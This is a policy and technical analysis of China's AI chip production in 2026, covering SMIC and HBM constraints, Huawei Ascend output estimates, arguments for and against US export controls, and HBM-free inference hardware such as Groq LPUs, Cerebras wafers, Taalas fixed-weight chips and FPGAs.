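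Other companies want the same wafers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design ability. Huawei has been building its own factories to escape this competition, and Patel and colleagues estimated that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024. So far, these factories do not seem to have become a second large source of wafers. In August 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) still described SMIC as China's only 7-nanometre-class foundry.

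### The shortage of HBM

Huawei used to get its HBM from South Korea. On 2 December 2024, BIS announced controls on HBM but didn't require full compliance until the end of the month. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung sent seven million stacks to China in those weeks. Chinese companies acquired about 13 million stacks in all, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

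The main domestic supplier is CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM. In 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that it would make about two million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 accelerators is for the Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with HBM, and includes HBM from a smaller company, XMC. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei ships these chips with 96 gigabytes of memory instead of the advertised 144, because CXMT can probably make stacks of eight dies in volume but not yet stacks of twelve.

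Even 240,000 may be too high. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* relays a Korean report that CXMT was still testing HBM3, the generation the 950DT needs, and was unlikely to mass-produce it in 2026. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume. Huawei sells memory under its own brand names but has not disclosed who makes it. But CXMT has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, an improved version of HBM3, and plans to expand production substantially in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026).

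Prices also suggest a severe shortage. TrendForce relays a Reuters report that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $35,000). Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which a dollar buys about 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's B300 as on the 950DT. At $35,000 the ratio is about six. Chinese chipmakers have been buying HBM on the grey market, typically at several times what buyers elsewhere pay. In early December Huawei asked potential customers for its next training chip, the 960DT, to supply their own HBM, according to *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026).

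Huawei is also designing its own HBM. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that the design's data connections are twice as dense as those in the chips the two Korean companies mass-produce. Peddie adds that its interface is 4,096 bits wide, twice the width of HBM4, the newest standard. The design could raise bandwidth considerably, but Huawei still needs a factory that can mass-produce the stacks.

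The control on HBM itself therefore has a large effect, and the controls on tools for making it have a smaller one. American companies need licences to sell China the machines that etch vertical holes through the dies and fill them with copper to connect the layers of a stack, but Epoch AI notes that Japan's Tokyo Electron can still sell China etching machines. As of September 2025, the Chinese memory maker CXMT was also not on the US Entity List.

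### Packaging

China depends less on suppliers that the United States can control for advanced packaging, the last step, than for any other step. Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades. Epoch AI surveyed the tools for stacking dies and found that most of the tools for aligning, bonding and inspecting dies are free of export controls. Sales figures are consistent with this, as China's share of revenue at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

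Huawei hopes to use this strength to make up for its foundry's weakness. It plans to stack one logic die on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding, so that two layers of older transistors fit in the area of one. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool. Each stack requires two working dies, and a large accelerator gives off far more heat than a phone chip, so Huawei does not plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack denser dies in 2028.

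### Output in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The table groups these accelerators by the memory they use. The last column converts them to H100 equivalents using Epoch AI's rates of about 0.5 for a 950 and about 0.79 for a 910C.

| Source of memory | Chip | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory slower than HBM, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
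| Foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled before 2026 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Half of the chips have no HBM and suit only part of inference. A third of the chips use foreign HBM, and these provide 43% of the computing power. Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei will have to replace most of that foreign HBM with memory from CXMT or smugglers. The smuggling estimate is speculative, since Epoch AI inferred it from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

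Other forecasts range from about 300,000 accelerators to two million. Patel and colleagues gave the lowest in September 2025. They assumed that Huawei would have no more foreign HBM and did not expect it to sell as many chips with slower memory. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* reports, citing Bloomberg, that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies, enough for 800,000 accelerators with two dies each. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* uses deliberately optimistic figures to test whether Huawei could catch up. According to TrendForce's summary of those figures, Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, but its computing power would still fall from 4% of Nvidia's to 2%.

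Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is less than 4% of that, or at most 6% at the extremes of the estimate's range. American companies together will add about 37 million H100-equivalents that year, including Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, if Nvidia's share of new chips is similar to its share of existing capacity, which is a little over 60%.

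China has other chipmakers too. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI GPUs, apparently in 2025, about twice Huawei's output that year. But many of the other companies' chips were less powerful than Huawei's, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei provides 80% of the computing power China produces. On that assumption, China's total for 2026 is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 3% of the American figure.

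This is still plenty for training large models. On paper, the 750,000 Ascends with HBM would make about 150 clusters that could each perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. At the throughput Meituan achieved, they would make 30 to 65. CSIS argues that a country's total matters less than how much of it one laboratory can use, and that China could concentrate its chips to match the largest American clusters, which then had about 100,000 GPUs. That gets harder as clusters grow. OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025 (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*), almost twice what Huawei will make in 2026.

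### The argument that controls hold the gap open

Supporters of the controls argue that leading AI will continue to need more compute, that China can't make enough of it without foreign machines and memory, and that the controls keep those out.

Statements from DeepSeek suggest that Chinese developers are short of chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. The technical report on its V3.2 model, published in December 2025, attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world partly to having less training compute than its American rivals. DeepSeek has a reason to complain because it would benefit from looser controls, but its reported purchasing plans are consistent with its statements. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by TrendForce, DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in one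 data centre in Inner Mongolia, which is half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

The evidence that foreign inputs matter is strongest for HBM. Patel and colleagues calculated that with unlimited HBM, Chinese factories could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026 instead of 300,000. This is an upper limit because it assumes SMIC would use all its advanced capacity for Ascends. They also point out that Chinese officials in trade talks asked the United States to relax its HBM controls but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

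The third premise is weaker, because China got much of its supply through gaps in the controls, including dies from TSMC, HBM stacks that Samsung rushed out in December 2024, and smuggled Nvidia chips. These sources were mostly temporary, though, and even smuggling HBM on a very large scale would not let Huawei catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply it in 2028, it would produce about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia that year.

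### The argument that controls pay for a rival

Critics of the controls argue that Chinese companies would rather buy from Nvidia, but if they can't, they buy from Huawei and others, which spend the money on better chips and factories. They say the United States would eventually lose both the Chinese market and its influence over the supply chain.

Sales have moved as this argument predicts. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reports TrendForce's forecasts for China's AI server market:

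| Supplier | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign companies, such as Nvidia and AMD | 34% | 21% |
| Chinese chip suppliers | 46% | 56% |
| Chinese internet companies' own designs | 20% | 23% |

Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. SMIC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 36% higher than a year earlier, and its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity. James attributes this partly to US sanctions, which have given SMIC a captive market. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also says the rollout of Chinese chips seemed to speed up as the controls tightened.

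The controls may also improve Huawei's software. Epoch AI, which generally finds the controls effective, suggests that they could push more developers onto Huawei's chips. Those developers would find faults for Huawei to fix, and the better software would then attract more users.

However, the timing does not prove that the controls caused the change, because the Chinese government has promoted domestic chips for more than a decade and now presses companies to use them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* mentions an effort to have domestic suppliers meet up to 80% of demand. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-owned Global Times, cites industry observers who consider the shift irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. If they are right, relaxing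 the controls would not win the market back. SMIC's results are also ambiguous evidence, because its co-chief executive credited the strong third quarter to power, specialty memory and controller chips for AI equipment, most of which do not need a 7-nanometre process.

A larger market share also doesn't mean that Chinese companies can make many more chips. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought its next training chip forward by nine months but admitted that it could not make enough to meet demand. While HBM is this scarce, extra demand mostly raises prices. The higher revenue can pay for new factories, but these take years to build, and Chinese companies can't buy EUV machines at any price.

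The two arguments are partly about different controls. Restrictions on finished chips create customers for Huawei, while restrictions on HBM and chipmaking equipment limit how many of those customers it can serve. The United States could in principle sell China more Nvidia chips to take business from Huawei and still withhold the equipment. The January 2026 rule is a step in this direction. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the rule could allow exports of up to one million chips.

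Those chips would provide about as much computing power as all the accelerators China makes in 2026. Huawei can already sell everything it produces, so they would mostly add to China's supply and do little to reduce Huawei's output. IFP estimates that with no limit on H200 exports, the American advantage in compute could shrink to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. Actual sales have been much smaller than the rule would permit. Nvidia said in its annual filing for fiscal 2026 that it was "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese data-centre market and expected no revenue from it.

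The case for competing with Huawei in this way will get stronger if HBM becomes plentiful in China, because lost orders would then reduce Huawei's production. Epoch AI expects CXMT to use 100,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Nvidia would then have 11 times as much usable HBM in 2028 as Huawei could get domestically, down from 73 times in 2026. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte would grow from 2.7 times to 9 times, so Huawei's output with Chinese HBM would still be about 1% of Nvidia's, or roughly one million H100-equivalents.

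In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, but about as many as the whole world had at the end of 2025. If export controls are helping to finance a serious rival to Nvidia, that rival will probably not approach Nvidia's scale until the 2030s. People who expect the most important advances in AI before then have good reason to accept this drawback, more so than people who expect a longer contest.

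## Inference chips that do without high-bandwidth memory

Chinese chipmakers' worst shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a chip that ran large models without it would weaken one of the most effective US controls. Such chips exist. The American company Groq designed its first language processing unit (LPU) for an old 14-nanometre process, without HBM or advanced packaging. Cerebras, also American, turns most of a silicon wafer into a single processor. The Canadian start-up Taalas builds a model's weights into the chip's circuits.

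### Why memory limits text generation

A language model answers in two stages. In *prefill* it reads the whole prompt at once, so the chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens. In *decoding* the model writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before, and the chip has to fetch the weights again for every token. *FengHuang* (2025), a proposal for new inference hardware, calculates that decoding with the Qwen3 model needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill.

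Serving many users together helps, but each user adds a *KV cache*, a store of intermediate results that the chip must also hold and read. According to *BOOST* (2026), DeepSeek's R1 model has 670 gigabytes of weights and needs another gigabyte of cache for every user with 32,000 tokens of context. HBM bandwidth has also grown more slowly than computing speed. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) reports that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

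Factors other than memory bandwidth also limit the speed of fast chips. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models of 7 to 8 billion weights serving one user. Nvidia's small L4 card used 81% of its memory bandwidth, but the H100 used only 27%, so other delays took up most of its time.

### How Groq spreads a model over many chips

Groq's answer is to keep all the weights in SRAM, right beside the multipliers. Groq (2024) specifies 230 megabytes of SRAM per chip and a bandwidth of up to 80 terabytes a second, 24 times the H100's. The drawback is capacity. An SRAM cell usually needs six transistors per bit, whereas DRAM needs one and a capacitor, so an LPU holds about 1/350 as much as an H100. A large model therefore has to occupy hundreds of LPUs:

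1. A compiler assigns each chip a slice of the model, and the chip loads those weights once.
2. The intermediate result for one token reaches the first group of chips, which multiply it by their weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, this result is a list of about 8,000 numbers.
3. The group passes its output to the next group and can start on another user's token.
4. After the last layer, the system picks the next token and sends it back to the start.

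The weights stay on their chips, which pass only small results to each other. The compiler also fixes the timing of every step in advance, including transfers between chips. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) contrasts this with GPUs, which do much of their scheduling as they run.

At 8 bits each, 70 billion weights take up 70 gigabytes, which fills the memory of 305 LPUs. Even if only one LPU worked at a time, reading all the weights at 80 terabytes a second would take 0.9 milliseconds, compared with 21 milliseconds on an H100. In practice, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), serving Llama 70B takes about 576 LPUs in nine racks, and each user gets about 300 tokens a second, roughly ten times as many as from an H100.

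The table compares that system with a server of eight H100s. For the LPU price, it uses the $20,000 listing for a single card that *Real-Time AI with Groq's LPU* gives. The LPU power figure is based on Groq's stated thermal design power of 275 watts per card and excludes host computers. The H100 price is a rough figure from when the chip was new.

| | 576 LPU cards | Server with eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
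| Memory | 132 gigabytes of SRAM | 640 gigabytes of HBM |
| Total memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 46,000 | 27 |
| Price | $11.5 million | $300,000 to $400,000 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 158 | About 10 |

The LPUs cost about 30 times as much and draw 15 times the power. A state with its own factory could pay far less for them, since a 14-nanometre wafer costs several thousand dollars and holds about 70 such chips. Power use is harder to reduce, and whether the electricity is worth paying for depends on how many people share the system.

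*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts the energy use at 1 to 3 joules per token. To reach even 3 joules at 158 kilowatts, the system must generate at least 53,000 tokens a second, which means serving about 175 users at full speed. But the weights leave only 62 gigabytes of SRAM free, and Llama 70B needs about 0.33 megabytes of cache for every token of context at 16 bits. That is enough for about 1,100 tokens of context each for 175 users. If each user needs 32,000 tokens, which programming agents can easily use, the system has room for only six users and uses almost 90 joules per token. The H100 server has room for 54 such users and would need about 4.5 joules per token if it used its full bandwidth. An LPU system is therefore a poor substitute for GPUs when many people have long conversations, although it is very fast for a few people.

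Nvidia evidently reached a similar conclusion. In December 2025 it licensed Groq's technology for a reported $20 billion and hired Groq's founder and core engineers. In March 2026 it unveiled the Groq 3 LPU, which has 500 megabytes of SRAM and 150 terabytes a second of bandwidth. Nvidia sells it in racks of 256 that work alongside its Rubin GPUs. The GPUs do the prefill, hold the KV caches and compute attention, while the LPUs handle the expert layers. The two exchange results for every token. Nvidia advertises up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as its previous racks at 400 tokens a second per user, a speed at which GPUs alone are inefficient. The system still needs HBM, because the Rubin GPUs contain it.

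LPUs are much less suited to training than to inference, mainly because they have so little memory. On arithmetic alone, the yardstick run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would take about 17,100 first-generation LPUs, at a list price of $342 million. But training LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion weights, would mean storing 16 bytes for each weight. That would fill about 111,000 LPUs, not counting intermediate results.

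### Whether US rules cover the LPU

Groq advertises 750 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives its chip a TPP of 6,000. Groq (2022) describes matrix units with two 320-by-320 multiplier grids each. The chip has two of these units running at 900 megahertz, which works out to 737 trillion operations a second, close to the advertised figure. Either figure puts the TPP above 4,800, so the chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter class. Its die measures 25 by 29 millimetres, for a performance density of 8.3, but density doesn't affect the classification at this TPP.

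The rule covers the LPU because of its arithmetic performance, but the chip could do without most of its multipliers. Removing 62% of them while keeping the die area the same would give it a TPP of about 2,300 and a density just under 3.2, outside both classes. It would keep all its SRAM and bandwidth, and would still have enough arithmetic to use weights as fast as it could read them. Nvidia exploited the same weakness with the H20, and BIS stopped that chip by letter. BIS could do the same to a redesigned LPU, but only after noticing it.

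The LPU also exposes the gap in the foundry rule. It has 26.8 billion transistors, according to *Tricking AI chips into Simulating the Human Brain* (2023), and no HBM. A foundry that packaged such a chip outside China could have shown that it was under the 30 billion limit and shipped it without a licence, even though its TPP is 25% above the main threshold. Since November 2026, designers with Chinese parent companies have no longer been able to rely on a transistor count.

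Nvidia's version, the Groq 3 LPU, has a higher TPP of about 9,600, since eight of them perform 9.6 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. That makes an August 2026 report puzzling. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*, The Information cited two Nvidia employees who said the company would ship the LPU to Chinese customers without changing its silicon, because it already complied with US rules. They also said Nvidia had rewritten the software so that the LPU could work with processors available in China.

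On Nvidia's own figures, the LPU can't be exempt from 3A090. It might comply in the sense that it meets the performance limits for case-by-case review, since its TPP is low enough and the bandwidth limit excludes SRAM. However, BIS also required that a chip already be on sale in the United States in January 2026, two months before Nvidia announced the LPU. Nvidia denied the report, and Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Denies Report it is Rolling Out China AI Chip By Year-End* (2026) quotes an Nvidia spokesperson as saying the company had "no LPU sales in the China market today". Chinese officials might have blocked the orders anyway, as they did with the H20.

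### Cerebras: a whole wafer that can also train

Cerebras makes each processor from a whole wafer, which avoids splitting a model over hundreds of chips. According to Cerebras, its third-generation processor covers 46,225 square millimetres, 57 times the area of an H100, and has 44 gigabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 21 petabytes a second. Two of these processors can hold 70 billion weights at 8 bits each, whereas Groq needs 305 chips.

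The processor can train models because the weights don't have to stay on the wafer. An external memory unit sends them to the wafer one layer at a time, the wafer computes the corrections, and the memory unit applies them. In 2023 the Emirati technology group G42 and its partners used Cerebras machines to train Jais, an Arabic and English model with 13 billion weights. The training took roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the yardstick run. Cerebras advertises 125 petaflops per processor, but that figure assumes many zeros in the data. The speed on dense matrices is probably 12 to 16 petaflops, in which case the yardstick run would need 200 to 270 processors at 40% utilisation.

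But these machines do little to undermine chip controls. Even at 12 petaflops, their TPP is about 190,000, or 40 times the main limit, so the rules cover them. Cerebras also depends on TSMC, which makes the processor at 5 nanometres. *What Cerebras Systems Inc. told the SEC could break it*, a summary of the company's disclosures, notes that Cerebras has no other source of wafers and no long-term commitment from TSMC.

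Cerebras's sales also depend heavily on export policy. In 2025 two related organisations in the United Arab Emirates provided 86% of its revenue, according to Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*. The company withdrew its first filing for a stock market listing that October, then filed again in April 2026 and went public. Its customers have since changed. Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, reports adjusted third-quarter revenue of $230.9 million, up 70% from a year earlier, and a backlog of $26 billion, much of it from OpenAI. Cerebras and Amazon plan to launch a service in early 2027 that splits inference between different kinds of chip, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems Q2 2026* (2026).

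### Taalas: one model per chip

Taalas removes the memory traffic almost completely. Its first chip, the HC1, can run only one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The factory writes the weights into the chip's wiring, and a small SRAM holds the KV cache and any fine-tuning. Taalas reports more than 17,000 tokens a second for one user, which is about 48 times the speed of an Nvidia GPU, according to 凤凰网's *AMD出手收购Taalas* (2026). Taalas ran the tests itself, though, and it stores the weights at such low precision that the model's answers get somewhat worse.

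A new model requires a new chip, but The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) explains that TSMC changes only two metal layers to make it, and that a customer can have working cards two months after supplying the weights. Each card draws about 200 watts. The next version, the HC2, should hold 20 billion weights per chip, so a trillion-weight model would need about 50. 凤凰网 estimates that Nvidia's system needs at least 2,000 LPUs and dozens of GPUs for a model of that size.

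The chipmaker AMD bought Taalas to add this technology to its own systems. It completed the purchase on 17 November 2026 for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*).

TPP is hard to apply to such a chip. At 17,000 tokens a second and two operations per weight, the HC1 performs about 272 trillion operations a second. If the longest input has 8 bits, its TPP is about 2,200 and its density 2.7, which puts it outside both classes. But the rule is based on peak speed, and one user's token occupies only one layer of the model at a time. If all 32 layers could work at once for different users, the TPP might be as high as 70,000.

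It is even unclear what counts as a multiplication. Taalas says that one transistor stores a 4-bit weight and does the multiplication, but keeps the method secret. Because a 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, one possible method is to multiply each input by all 16 and use each weight to select the right product. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns would then take about 65,000 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. An exporter who counted only the physical multipliers would get a score about 250 times too low.

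Even a precise count of an HC1's TPP would not measure the risk it poses. TPP works for a GPU because arithmetic speed indicates what the owner could train or run on it. The owner of an HC1 can't train models on it, and can run only Llama 3.1 8B and its fine-tuned versions. The risk depends on which model the chip contains and how many tokens it can generate. Since Llama's weights are public, exporting an HC1 gives the buyer cheap, fast access to a weak model that anyone can download. A chip containing a frontier model with secret weights would be a physical copy of that model, and a skilled laboratory might be able to read the weights out of it. Exports of such a chip should be covered by a rule about models. BIS wrote one for the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025, but announced in May that it would not enforce it.

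The foundry rule would apply to the HC1 even if a TPP threshold did not, because the chip has 53 billion transistors at 6 nanometres. The foundry also has to make new masks for each model that a company turns into hardware, which gives a regulator a record of every such model.

### What China could do with these designs

No Chinese company appears to sell a close equivalent of any of these chips in volume. The nearest product without HBM is Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which suits prefill better than decoding. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences have designed a fixed-weight chip, but nobody has built it. Their paper, *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), estimates that such chips would cost $186 million over three years for a large inference service, or $275 million if the model changed every year, compared with $530 million for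 GPUs.

Groq's approach would suit Chinese factories in that it does not depend on the most advanced manufacturing. SMIC has made 14-nanometre chips since 2019, so it could in principle produce something like the first LPU without EUV machines, HBM or advanced packaging. SMIC would also lose little by using its 7-nanometre process instead of a newer one, because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. A TSMC cell takes up about 0.027 square micrometres at 7 nanometres and 0.021 at both 5 and 3.

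Capacity is again the difficulty. Suppose Huawei made chips the size of Groq's, with 500 megabytes of SRAM each, using the 10,000 wafers a month assumed earlier for the Ascend 950.

1. Each wafer has room for about 73 of these chips, so a year's wafers hold 8.8 million.
2. If every chip worked, they would contain 4.4 million gigabytes of SRAM. The 240,000 Ascend 950DTs that Chinese HBM can equip in 2026 have 23 million gigabytes between them.
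3. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, only 15% of the chips would work. The total would then be about 660,000 gigabytes, or 3% of the HBM. Spare memory cells would improve on that, since they can replace faulty ones.

So SRAM cannot replace even China's small supply of HBM for storing data, but it could make that supply go further. At 4 bits per weight, 660,000 gigabytes of SRAM would hold about 800 copies of LongCat-2.0, and each copy could serve many users at high speed if other chips held the users' KV caches. If those other chips were 950PRs, China would have a version of Nvidia's paired system that uses no HBM. It would be slower at attention and would need new software, but the estimates for 2026 suggest that China has far more 7-nanometre wafers than it has HBM to pair with them.

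Inference chips without high-bandwidth memory matter more as developers use more of their computing for inference. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and agents call a model repeatedly, so slow decoding delays every step. A country that can't match American training runs could still run many fast agents on a good open model. BIS could count SRAM in its bandwidth limit, but that could also restrict ordinary CPUs and gaming cards, whose caches deliver terabytes a second. To avoid this, the limit would also need to include SRAM capacity, measured across the whole system when chips are linked.

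Fast inference also speeds up reinforcement learning, a part of training that developers use to improve reasoning models. The model generates many attempts at a problem, and a program rewards the good ones. Generating the attempts is ordinary decoding and can take up most of the time. LPUs could handle this step while GPUs or Ascends calculated the weight updates, because the LPUs' SRAM can be rewritten with the new weights each time. Taalas's chips could not be used this way because their weights are fixed. Pre-training would still need the large memory and fast arithmetic of conventional accelerators.

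## Language models on FPGAs

A company can buy a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) and load its own circuit into it instead of ordering a custom chip from a foundry. It can load a different circuit the next day. Several research teams have run language models on FPGAs, and two American start-ups, Positron and ElastixAI, have built AI servers around them.

### What rewirable circuits cost

Most of an FPGA consists of logic blocks built around *lookup tables*. A lookup table is a tiny memory, typically of 64 bits, that takes six yes-or-no signals and returns the bit stored for that combination. An engineer can make it compute any logical function of the six signals by choosing the 64 bits. Ready-made blocks for multiplying and adding numbers sit among the logic blocks, along with small SRAM memories. A grid of wires runs between all of these, and switches determine which wires connect. The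 owner sets the tables and switches by loading a file.

Altera's *Agilex® 7 M-Series* describes one of the largest current FPGAs. It has up to 3.9 million logic elements, 12,300 arithmetic blocks and 46 megabytes of on-chip memory, with up to 32 gigabytes of HBM in the same package. Engineers usually put a language model on such a chip in four steps:

1. They compress the weights to about four bits each, because an FPGA's memory is smaller and slower than a data-centre GPU's.
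2. They design chains or grids of arithmetic blocks, much like a systolic array, and circuits for the steps between multiplications.
3. Design software assigns each part of the circuit to a physical block and finds a route for every wire.
4. They load the resulting file and put the weights in HBM. The chip then streams the weights through its multipliers and keeps intermediate results in on-chip memory.

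Engineers can adapt an FPGA's circuit to any number format, including weights of three or five bits, whereas a GPU handles only a few formats efficiently. But signals in an FPGA pass through switches that take up area, add delay and use energy, while a fixed chip connects its parts with metal alone. In 2007, Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose of the University of Toronto compared the same circuits on FPGAs and fixed chips, both at 90 nanometres. On the FPGAs, circuits made only of logic blocks took up about 35 times the area, ran three to five times slower and used about 14 times as much dynamic power. Ready-made arithmetic and memory blocks roughly halved the extra area.

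The gap is still large at newer nodes. *LUT-LLM* (He, Ye et al., 2025) compares AMD's Alveo V80 FPGA card with Nvidia's A100, both made at 7 nanometres. The paper's circuit runs at 250 megahertz on the V80, while the A100 runs at 1,065. At 250 megahertz, the V80 can do at most 5.3 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with the A100's 312 trillion. Some of this 59-fold difference arises because Nvidia fills much of its chip with 16-bit multipliers. At 8 bits, the difference falls to 25-fold.

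### Research systems

FPGAs can still compete at generating text for a single user, because memory bandwidth limits that task and leaves a GPU's multipliers mostly idle. In *FlightLLM*, Dai, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on an $8,000 Alveo U280 card. They compressed the weights to an average of 3.5 bits and removed some, and their circuit skipped the resulting zeros. The circuit also kept intermediate results on the chip while generating text, which helped raise its use of the memory bandwidth from 36% to 66%. The card generated 55 tokens a second at 45 watts, according to a later comparison in *SwiftKV* (2026). Dai and colleagues reported 5.5 times as many tokens per joule as Nvidia's V100S, and 3.8 times as many as the A100.

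Those GPUs were an easy test. The V100S was already two generations old, and both GPUs used 8-bit weights, so they had to read more than twice as much data per token as the FPGA. The paper also reports that an A100 running newer software with 4-bit weights reached 197 tokens a second, while a more advanced FPGA, which the team only simulated, reached 92.5. The FPGA's advantage shrank as the number of simultaneous users grew.

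He et al. later confirmed that comparisons between FPGAs and GPUs depend heavily on the GPU's software. They found that an A100 with well-tuned software ran Llama 2 between 2 and 6.4 times as fast as the best earlier FPGA designs, with similar or better energy efficiency. They responded by replacing most multiplications with table lookups. Suppose a circuit has to multiply the input pair (6, 3) by the weight pair (2, 3), which gives 21. It finds the closest pair in a short list of typical inputs, say (6, 2), and looks up the precalculated answer for that pair, 18. Training adjusts the model to tolerate such errors.

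With this method, a V80 ran Qwen 3, a model with 1.7 billion weights, 1.46 times as fast as an A100 using 16-bit weights, and generated text 1.10 times as fast as one using 4-bit weights. It also produced at least three times as many tokens per joule. The model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 33.1 to 30.8. But a model this small leaves much of a GPU's bandwidth unused. In an extrapolation to a model with 32 billion weights, the V80 was 20% slower than the 4-bit A100.

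Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *FlexLLM*, made FPGAs easier to program. They built a system for Llama 3.2, with about a billion weights, in under two months and about a thousand lines of code. The system uses one circuit to read the prompt and another to write the answer, and the U280 can switch between them in about 0.3 seconds. The system generated 144 tokens a second, which the paper reports as 1.64 times the A100's speed on average. That implies about 90 tokens a second for the A100, although its memory is fast enough to read the model's weights almost 800 times a second. The A100 was running general-purpose software with 16-bit weights. Compared with tuned 4-bit software on the GPU, the U280 used less energy only for long answers. The paper's claim of higher speed in that comparison is based on projected performance for a V80.

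*SymbolicLight V2* (2026) uses a newer GPU, but its comparison has a similar problem. With a short prompt, an Alveo U50C FPGA card running a specially designed model generated 518 tokens a second, compared with 407 for an RTX 5090 gaming card, and used about one-seventh as much energy per token. But the GPU used 32-bit numbers and drew only about 165 of the 575 watts it is designed for, so it was probably idle much of the time. With a 256-token prompt, the GPU was more than twice as fast overall, because the FPGA took 425 milliseconds to process the prompt.

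Linking several FPGAs allows them to run larger models, but the published speeds are modest. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes DFX, a machine with four U280 FPGAs that ran the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 at about 120 tokens a second. *MCF* (2026) reports 17.3 tokens a second for a model of the same size on four small, low-power boards.

### Positron's server

Former members of Groq founded Positron in 2023. Its Atlas server contains eight Altera Agilex 7 FPGAs, according to eeNews Europe's *Positron raises $23.5m for FPGA-based sustainable AI*. Peddie reports in *Positron jumps up to the big-league investment circle* that the server uses about 93% of its theoretical HBM bandwidth, by the company's own measurements.

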